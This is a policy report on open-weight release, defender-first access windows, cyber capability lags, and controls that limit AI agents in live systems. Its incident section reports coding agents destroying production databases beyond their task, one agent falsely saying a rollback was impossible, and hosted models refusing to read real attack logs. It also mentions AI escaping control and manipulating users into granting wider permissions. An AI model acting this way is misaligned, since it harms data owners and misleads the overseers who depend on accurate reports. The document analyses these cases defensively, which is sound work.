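Several benefits of open weights come from the same lack of central control that makes misuse hard to stop. Outside researchers can examine how an open model works and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Much research on durable safeguards also depends on open models, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study how filtering affects their internal workings.

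Released weights also help with privacy, since a hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to a technology company. The monitoring that lets a provider detect misuse also lets it read what honest customers write, so keeping information private means losing some oversight.

Open models also let small companies compete without paying for training from scratch, and they give countries an alternative to foreign suppliers. The French company Mistral presents open weights as a way for France to gain independence in AI. A user with a local copy can keep working if a provider closes or a government suspends a hosted model, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

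The economic value of open-weight models is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it and had to rely on comparisons. One economic study projects that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than a year earlier. These figures show that many people build on open tools, but they do not measure how much would be lost if developers held back only the few most dangerous models.

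### Releasing a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues want developers to make a model only as open as its demonstrated safety allows. Government AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and publish the methods for testing them. Most models, including those already public, could stay open. For a frontier model that crosses a threshold but has clear scientific value, the Centre for Future Generations report proposes two restricted forms of access:

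- In a **sandbox**, researchers can work with the model but never receive the weights.
- In a **verified-access programme**, researchers can download the weights after proving who they are and agreeing to security rules. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive data in a similar way.

Sandbox access is easier to reverse than verified downloads. The developer can close a sandbox in an afternoon, but every download creates another copy, and one careless or dishonest recipient could make the weights public. The developer should therefore complete its worst-case tests before the first download, even if only a hundred researchers will receive the model. It could run the sandbox first and learn from it, because mistakes there can still be corrected.

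Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to release part of a model. A developer could keep some of it on its own servers, so that users cannot run the rest alone. This slows the model down because the two parts must constantly exchange data, and attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. Hardware locks would tie a model to particular machines, but they require specialised equipment. A developer could also release an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted. This is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

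Graded release costs money, and a developer that adopts it alone may achieve little. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so they don't show that R1 was equally dangerous. But no common standard required DeepSeek to test whether it was. Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to agree on such standards. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

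Some developers may publish anyway, so the report recommends preparations that do not depend on their cooperation. Governments could tighten oversight of laboratory equipment and the materials used to make weapons, set up teams to detect and respond to AI-assisted attacks, and run drills based on the misuse of an open model. They can begin all of these measures before a dangerous model appears, and the measures remain useful after the weights have spread.

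## Giving defenders access first

Preparations like these take time, and a developer can allow more time for them by delaying general access to a dangerous capability. The delay can help even when everyone knows it will end. If other developers will match a model within a year, the people who maintain browsers, hospital networks and power grids can spend that time repairing weaknesses that attackers would otherwise use the model to find.

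One way to do this is staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and checks for problems before each one. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of release decisions. Another is a defender-first window, which lets selected defenders use a new capability before it becomes generally available. Both also leave time for preparations that don't require AI.

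In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Toner opposes trying to stop the spread permanently. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban would have to cover more and more people with ordinary computers, which would make it more invasive and less effective over time.

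Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner, which doesn't restrict access for honest users. For example, OpenAI reported alongside its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun. She offers only a sketch of how to use the time, which includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

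*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures by when they interrupt the harm. Avoidance discourages people from using an available capability dangerously, defence blocks or reduces the first harm when somebody does, and remedy limits the harm that follows. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, these might mean prosecuting ransomware gangs, fixing vulnerable software and practising how to treat patients from paper records. According to the paper, some adaptation is likely to happen by itself, but not enough without deliberate investment.

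A buffer can also be too short. Toner worries that several threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She does not expect the approach to help much against AI systems that escape human control, a problem people have no experience adapting to.

Defenders with early access have one lasting advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that the companies with the most computing power keep producing the strongest models, and could use them to defend against weaker models that have spread. This may not work where attacking is much easier than defending. Regulators would need experiments with advanced models to find out beforehand whether it works, which requires developers to share those models securely with trusted researchers.

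### The precedent in software security

People who find a flaw in someone else's software often report it privately and publish the details later, so that the vendor can repair it first. Arora, Telang and Xu worked out in 2008 how long this delay should be. Commey describes a defender-first window, in which defenders get access to an AI capability before others, as having the same structure. The AI developer risks an adversary obtaining a comparable capability by another route, such as a rival's release, theft or independent development, just as a vendor risks someone else discovering the flaw before the repair is ready.

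Preparing defenders for a new AI model is harder than the comparison with disclosing a software flaw suggests. A software flaw usually has one vendor who can repair it, but a model that is good at finding flaws can be used against almost every program in use, including many whose maintainers have never heard of the access programme. A published model can also go on finding new flaws, whereas publishing a repaired flaw reveals only that one.

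A software fix protects people only once they install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update Firefox (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Defenders' early access therefore has to last long enough for them to find flaws and fix them, and for users to install the fixes.

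### How far behind open models are

The easiest substitute to track is an open-weight model that has caught up. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity tests. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released four months earlier.

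UK AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives this result less weight because it had few such networks. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer cyber estimate, from October 2026, which is at the upper end of that range.

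| Measurement | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, cyber tests, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, general abilities, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general abilities, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, cyber tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than they are overall. The two cyber series use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again, but it also gives no evidence that the gap is still closing.

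These lags measure how old a hosted model was when an open model matched it. The wait for an open equivalent of today's best model could be longer or shorter. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and the institute warns that its lag does not predict when open models will make the same jump.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released three months later, was still significantly below the newest frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tests based on flaws in the Chrome browser, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3 completed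 the whole attack on The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere.

A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, though this remains unproven. The Decoder suggests this could explain the gap, since Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests and would have kept answers to them out of the copied outputs. If so, filters on a hosted model give defenders more time as well as stopping individual users.

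Other errors push the estimates in both directions. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be shorter. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but that private tests may overstate it because the companies hosting open models run them poorly.

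A small lag in ability can matter more when the open model is cheap. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. But a model that anyone can download may still be hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so most small hospitals and lone criminals could not run it.

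### The chance that protection comes first

Commey's model gives the probability that a defender-first window achieves anything. He calls the time at which selected defenders finish deploying their protection T_P, the time at which a sophisticated adversary obtains a substitute T_S, and the length of the window τ. The defenders get an exclusive head start only if they finish before both the substitute and the public release:

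T_P < min(T_S, τ)

He assumes that both waiting times are independent and exponential, which means that the chance of the event happening in the next week is the same however long people have already waited. Deployment happens at rate μ and substitution at rate λ_S, both per year, so the average waits are 1/μ and 1/λ_S years. At each moment in the window, the model multiplies the chance that deployment finishes then by the chance that the adversary still has no substitute. Adding these up over the whole window gives:

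probability = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline for λ_S is 0.95 per year, which means an average wait of just over a year. If deployment takes six months on average, μ is 2, and a half-year window succeeds with probability 0.52. A longer window cannot raise that probability above 0.68. If deployment takes two months on average, μ is 6, and the same half-year window succeeds with probability 0.84.

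These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 and his widest range stops at 5, so 6 represents very fast deployment. The table adds a faster adversary, who needs six months on average.

| Average time to deploy | Average time to a substitute | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
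| 2 months | 12.6 months | 71% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 32% | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 65% | 74% | 75% | 75% |

Against the slower adversary, defenders who deploy in two months do better with a three-month window than defenders who take six months do with unlimited time. A developer should therefore fund repairs and installation before it considers a longer embargo. If deployment is very slow, the window helps very little. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average, the adversary takes three months, and a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time.

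The exponential assumption lowers the defenders' chances considerably. If the substitute arrived at exactly six months instead of six months on average, and no public release came sooner, slow defenders would finish first 63% of the time instead of 50%, and fast ones 95% instead of 75%. Open-weight releases are more predictable than a constant weekly chance implies, but theft is not, so the true figures are probably somewhere between these estimates.

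UK AISI's figure of four to seven months shouldn't be used directly as the adversary's waiting time in the formula. A state agency may steal the weights long before an open model catches up, and a criminal group may need months to make use of an open model after it catches up. The formula also describes a single representative deployment, and leaves out repairs that don't work and recipients who leak the model. The 84% chance of protection applies only to the admitted organisations.

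### What defenders have done with early access

Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak use such models to find and repair flaws with companies, foundations, governments and non-profit groups. jyn credits both programmes with a lot of good work, but notes that the companies turned them into products after the initial funding.

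Firefox provides the clearest evidence of repairs. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in February 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. Mozilla later gained access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

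Mozilla credits better models and its own improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms, so early access alone would not have produced this result. The total also doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. Still, Mozilla used the defender-first window as intended, fixing a very large number of flaws while the strongest open models were well behind Mythos. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively".

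That may be true of Firefox, which has full-time security staff and a quick way to deliver updates. But even Firefox publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published fixes that had not yet shipped to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The model did not have to find the flaws, because the fixes showed where they were. Every fix that defenders make during a window can therefore start a second, much shorter race to update users before attackers exploit the flaw. Defenders can shorten it further by shipping sooner or publishing the code later.

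There is much less public evidence about repairs made with GPT-6 Astra, whose most advanced cyber functions OpenAI initially gave to a small group of testers. A count of repairs also can't show whether defenders had early access for long enough, because that depends on the flaws that remain. Defenders would need to know how much of the software that society relies on had a maintainer in the programme, and how many of its users had installed the fixes.

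Z.ai tried a much shorter delay with GLM-5.3. It published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a release would be a bad idea, but it would do little as a defender-first window. With Commey's baseline adversary, a two-week window succeeds about 7% of the time if deployment takes six months on average, and about 20% of the time if it takes two months.

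### Who waits longer

Holding a model back also delays defenders who are not on the list. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, but the hosted models they tried first refused to read real attack commands. They finished the work by running GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey cautions that a single incident cannot show how often such refusals happen or how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

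In his model, withholding a capability gives sophisticated adversaries more time with it than ordinary defenders, counting later years for less, exactly when adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate (λ_S) than defenders do (λ_D). In his baseline, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so defenders wait about four and a half months longer.

Release would then help defenders more than these adversaries, provided the capability is equally useful to both. In the baseline, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year of restriction, and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release raises both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

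But an opportunist who would never steal or build a model gains the full 100 points from release, because the restriction had kept the capability from him entirely. The capability may also be worth more to attackers than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers more because they get five times as much use out of the capability. Published weights also can't be recalled, so any lasting harm from them counts against release even if defenders gain more at first.

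For the same reasons, a restriction can be worth keeping even after a hostile state has obtained its own version of the capability. The restriction no longer affects that state, and it deprives some defenders of a useful tool, but it may still keep the capability from many weaker attackers.

The public argument is largely about how fast defenders can use what they get. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that open systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face used an open model during an emergency, which few hospitals could have done.

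Lawfare points out that open models were improving quickly while Anthropic restricted Mythos. Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, was competitive on structured security tasks with hosted models only one or two months older. It was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that made Mythos worth restricting. Progress in open models is a reason for defenders to use their early access quickly, and it becomes a reason to end the restriction once open models can do the same things.

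Giving defenders access first also requires someone to choose who gets early access. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to push for limiting frontier models to trusted partners, and he thinks many of the security concerns are real. But he fears that temporary measures will leave control of the technology with intelligence agencies or political appointees, so he wants to divide that control among civilian agencies, the legislature and outside bodies. A fixed end date would also help, because controlling a list of approved users is less valuable if the list expires.

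### Four release policies compared

Commey combines these considerations in a computer model that compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by release with safeguards, immediate release of open weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards but that many casual ones will not bother. For each policy, the model adds up the benefits and harms over time and subtracts a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. It repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions.

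| Policy | Score at baseline | Best in reference range | Best in widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Higher scores are better, so the window is slightly better at the baseline. The best window there lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because he capped the length at two years and the result was close to that cap.

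The percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases when he narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when he widens them. In almost a fifth of the reference-range cases where the window is best, it is practically tied with another option.

The assumed amount of casual misuse affects which policy is best more than the speed of adversaries does. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. With slow adversaries it is best in 25.3% of cases, and with fast ones in 12.9%. The assumed benefits of openness also matter more than adversary speed, and Commey never varies the order in which he ranks the policies by benefit. People who disagree about release may therefore agree about how quickly adversaries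 will catch up, but disagree about how many amateurs would misuse the model or how much privacy and competition are worth.

The model is more useful as a list of what to measure than as a guide to which policy is best. Before claiming that a delay protects anyone, a developer should estimate how soon each group of attackers and defenders could get the capability elsewhere, and how long defenders need to use their access to get protections installed. Commey wants developers to tie a window to milestones, such as tested patches and open-source projects covered, and to reconsider it if a foreign model catches up or promised repairs don't arrive.

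Developers have mixed motives for managing early access well. A company earns money from controlled access whether or not defenders use the head start, and another may release early to undercut a competitor, even though misuse would harm other people. If a company publishes how many repairs its defenders have installed, outsiders can at least tell whether defenders are getting a head start or the company is just launching a product to a few customers.

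## Agents in live systems: limiting access and keeping actions reversible

The organisation that gives an agent privileges in its production systems decides how much damage the agent can do, even though the developer decides who may use the model. An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone has seen it, whereas somebody still has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

Agents also work faster than people can supervise them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, an owner who noticed after half a minute would already have lost about 14,000 files.

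A harness is the software that connects an agent's model to files, accounts and tools. It determines which actions the agent can take, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains. An organisation can therefore limit an agent through the harness and the systems behind it, even if it cannot change the model or predict the model's behaviour.

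### Three classes of action

How tightly to control an action depends on what people can do about it afterwards. An action is *undoable* if someone can restore the earlier state, for example by retrieving a deleted file. It is *compensable* if nobody can take it back but a second action can offset it, as a refund offsets a mistaken payment. It is *irreversible* if neither is possible, as when a secret reaches someone who should not have it.

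Database researchers drew similar distinctions long before AI agents existed. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) separates protected actions, which a system can undo, from real actions, which it cannot, such as a cash machine paying out money. A third group, such as changes to temporary files, needs no undoing. Once a database has made a change permanent, only a further transaction can correct it. Similarly, an employer that has underpaid someone pays the difference, and an accountant leaves a wrong entry in the books and adds a correcting one.

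Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this idea into a method. They were concerned with long jobs that lock parts of a database and keep everyone else waiting. They proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole job finishes:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

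or it stops after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction reverses the effect of one step rather than restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations and a job adds one, making 101. Two other customers book before the job fails, so there are now 103. Resetting the count to 100 would erase their bookings. The compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 102.

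*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* reserves compensation for cases in which another transaction has already read the result of the one being reversed. Whether an action can be undone may therefore change over time. An email can be undone while it waits in the outbox, but after delivery it can at best be compensated for.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also had to solve a timing problem. After a crash, the system needs the code for the compensating transactions, so that code has to be in safe storage before the step it would reverse takes effect. This is the principle of preparing the response first, applied to a single database operation.

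Their method gives the last step no compensating transaction, because the job is complete once that step has finished. An irreversible action should therefore come last, after every other step has succeeded. But the guarantee covers only jobs that stop partway. If an agent completes the wrong job, the organisation needs a way to compensate for every step, including the last.

### One request from start to finish

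Suppose an online shop asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records, refund customers who paid twice for a £20 subscription because they had two accounts, and email them about the refund. The agent finds 500 apparent duplicates and 300 apparent double payments. But in 24 of the 300 cases, the two accounts belong to different people, such as a father and son with the same name and address.

An agent should log in under its own identity. If it uses an employee's account, staff can't tell from the log which actions were the agent's, and they can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

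The next control point is what that identity may do. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control over AI, apply this principle by first asking whether the agent needs a given affordance, meaning a tool or connection through which it can affect the world. They then restrict its permissions, meaning what it may do with the affordances that remain. The shop's agent needs a connection to the payment service, but it only needs permission to refund up to £20 per customer. It doesn't need to delete tables or change staff accounts.

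PocketOS's founder, Crane, similarly wants cloud providers to offer keys that owners can limit by operation, environment and resource, as heYou explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The shop could then issue a key that allows merging records but not deleting them, works only in the test copy until the rehearsal is over, and opens only the customer database.

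The key should also expire when the job ends. The PocketOS key was long-lived and stored in a file on the user's computer. Abdelwahab describes another Railway connection for agents, where the user logs in through a browser, chooses the projects and gets a short-lived token that is never saved to disk. A short lifetime prevents an agent from using a forgotten key it finds months later, but does little to prevent misuse of a key that is still valid.

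The agent should do the whole job on a test copy, with imitation payment and email services, before it changes anything real. The test copy has to be technically separate from the live system. Abdelwahab points out that people know "production" and "staging" (the test copy) mean different things even when the API treats them the same, but an agent often doesn't. When Crane asked his agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but technical separation makes such a guess harmless.

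Staff then review the rehearsal results and approve the live run. They can approve the merges quickly if the shop keeps both original records, but they should check the refunds more carefully and the emails most carefully. Railway's dashboard similarly collects proposed changes for the user to review, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys them. Crane adds that the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, so the shop's payment service should reject any refund that no employee has approved, regardless of the agent's instructions.

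During the live run, every change goes into a log that the agent can add to but cannot edit or delete. Gray recommended storing the log on several devices that fail independently. The log should contain both original records for each merge, because whoever reverses the merge will need them.

The backups stay in a separate account that the agent cannot reach. Staff also need a single place to cancel the agent's identity and all its keys. Homeland Security Newswire recommends testing that this cancellation ends the agent's access before granting any.

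If nobody notices the 24 errors, the agent merges the records of 24 pairs of strangers, refunds £480 by mistake and emails 24 people about it.

| Mistaken action | Class | What the shop needs beforehand | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two strangers' records | Undoable | Both original records and a log of later changes | Some staff time |
| Refunding £20 | Compensable | A way to charge again, and someone to handle complaints | Annoyed customers, and money that some of them keep |
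| Telling a customer about the refund | Compensable once delivered | A correction ready to send | Confusion |
| Sending one customer's order history to another | Irreversible once delivered | A check before sending | The disclosure |

Staff should reverse the 24 merges one by one, because restoring the database from the previous night's backup would also erase every order placed since, much like resetting the flight to 100 reservations. If a quarter of the customers keep their refunds, the shop loses £120, so it might reasonably let the agent issue small refunds unsupervised up to a daily limit. But no daily limit would make it acceptable to disclose customers' order histories. The simplest protection is to leave private details out of the email and ask customers to log in, so that the shop can correct any mistake in the message.

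### Live data that agents have destroyed

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The system lacked a control separating development data from live data. According to Fortune, Replit then made this separation automatic, improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

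Lemkin got his data back, but he might easily have given up, because the agent told him that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible. He later posted that the rollback had worked, as LatestLY shows. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback includes database changes. The recovery mechanism existed, but Lemkin was relying on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him about it, so staff need recovery instructions that the agent didn't write.

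On 26 February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the platform behind DataTalks.Club's online courses, including two and a half years of students' submissions. He describes the loss, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a file listing what exists. He had changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform treated the live platform as missing and the agent started building duplicates.

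Grigorev noticed and stopped it. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates while he fetched the old file. The agent loaded the file, which listed the real platform, then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command because it would be cleaner than deleting things individually. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command removed the database, the network around it and the automatic backups.

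Several controls were missing. Grigorev had put two projects into one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had recommended keeping them apart. He had no deletion protection and no backup that the command couldn't delete. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, once he had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. He has since added deletion protection, independent backups and an automated job that restores a backup every day and runs a query to check that it works.

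At PocketOS, Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. He says Railway offered no way to restrict such tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens with narrower access but concedes that the creation process did not make the choice obvious. On either account, the customer's token gave far more access than the task needed.

Until Railway recovered the database, Crane had only a three-month-old backup. He spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. This manual compensation was incomplete. The payment company was still billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts in the restored database. Railway could recover everything because it also keeps off-site disaster backups. The deletion had made the ordinary backups appear unavailable, and Railway now delays their deletion as well.

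*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for the test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Antipov blames the agent's unrestricted permissions.

Grigorev and Crane got their data back because their providers held copies that neither the agents nor the customers could reach. This is the right design, but neither man had arranged it or knew he could depend on it. The publicised cases may also make recovery look more common than it is, since a company that has permanently lost its customers' data has little reason to write about it.

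### What approval costs

Asking a person to approve every action can become a weaker safeguard over time, because someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests will probably read the next one less carefully. Claude Code has settings that require approval, but Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that some programmers let the agent decide more for itself to save time. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one anonymous remark, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

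A quick review can also miss the problem. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick check, but would have brought down the company's database. Grigorev was paying attention and had already stopped his agent once that evening, but he needed better information. A request to "delete the live course database and all its backups" would have been much harder to accept than one to run a cleaner command.

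Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly. The reviewer needs 100 minutes and will soon be tempted to rush through them in ten. If only five of those actions are irreversible, the operator can let the others run without review, provided they can be undone for a set period. The reviewer can then spend five minutes on each irreversible action, ten times as long as before, and finish in 25 minutes.

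Approving refunds in batches takes less of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer has to check enough of them to catch errors. Of the shop's 300 refunds, 24 are wrong. Checking ten at random gives a 57% chance of including at least one wrong refund, and checking 50 gives a 99% chance. If the reviewer overlooks half the errors out of habit or haste, the chances of catching one fall to about 34% and 88%. Even a careful reviewer may mistake a father and son with the same name for one person, so the shop would need to show dates of birth or something else that tells them apart.

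Review also uses up some of the time AI saves. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, cited by Nolan, nearly 30% of senior developers said correcting AI output took most of the time they had gained, compared with 17% of junior developers. Those figures are about code and are more than a year old, but a company that bought an agent to save labour will likewise want to require fewer approvals.

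Amazon's outages show that it can be hard to establish afterwards whether approval failed. The Financial Times reported that a December outage at AWS followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make. Amazon called it user error. After further outages in March 2026, CNBC reported that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and blamed systems that let an engineering team's mistake spread too far, so even by its own account the limits on access were too loose.

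### Guidance, and why permissions tend to grow

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls this weakness "excessive agency" and includes it in its 2025 list of the main risks in language-model applications. The term describes a system that has more authority than its task requires. According to SC Media, the excess may lie in the tools an agent can use, the permissions it has or the decisions it can make alone. PocketOS's token gave too much permission, and Grigorev left too many decisions to his agent. The category is useful because it directs attention to the authority an organisation has granted, which it can change today, rather than to the model's behaviour, which is mostly outside its control.

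Government guidance is more general. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework puts governance first because efforts to measure and manage risk will not last unless someone is accountable for them. Guidelines published the same year by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, call for controls that prevent harm as well as ones that detect and respond to it. SC Media argues that current AI security products rely heavily on detection, which starts working after the harmful action. It gives no figures, but the incidents fit this description, and the victims did not need an alarm to know that their databases were gone.

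TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a security manager at Forescout, goes into more detail. It lists measures to have in place before an agent misbehaves, including separate identities, short-lived credentials, no network access by default and rehearsed rollbacks. The writer works for a company that sells security, but most of these measures would have helped in at least one of the cases above. The article draws on the July break-in at Hugging Face and on three incidents at Anthropic, where the instructions and the technology set different boundaries.

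An agent that keeps running into strict limits is also less useful, and an annoyed employee may respond by giving it an administrator's key. Providers can make this less likely by making a key with narrow permissions the easiest kind to create. Abdelwahab admits that at Railway the easiest route led to a key with broad permissions.

Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to push organisations to give agents wider permissions in more important settings. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. Convenience alone may also widen permissions. Each new task is a reason to add one, and removing one is risky because nobody is sure which jobs depend on it.

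After a year, the shop's agent might be handling 300 refunds a day. If each takes a person five minutes, withdrawing the agent's permission would create 25 hours of work a day, enough for at least three full-time employees. The people who used to do it may have left or forgotten how. Grigorev could immediately stop his agent from running commands because he knew how to run them himself.

The shop can prepare for this while the agent is still new. It can give every permission an end date, so that somebody has to justify renewing it. It can also have employees process a share of the refunds by hand to stay in practice. If it keeps permissions separate and the refunds go wrong, staff can withdraw only the refund permission, or switch the agent to preparing refunds for people to issue, without stopping its other work.

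## Detecting and stopping an agent before the damage is permanent

Withdrawing a permission protects only what the agent has not yet damaged, so it matters how quickly staff can do it. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide to intervene and carry out the decision. The reaction time T is the sum of those three delays:

T = detection + decision + execution

A stop succeeds if T is shorter than the time the harm needs to become permanent. For an agent that takes many small actions, it helps to estimate how many irreversible ones it will complete before it halts. If it takes r actions per second and a share q of them are irreversible, the expected number is:

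r · T · q

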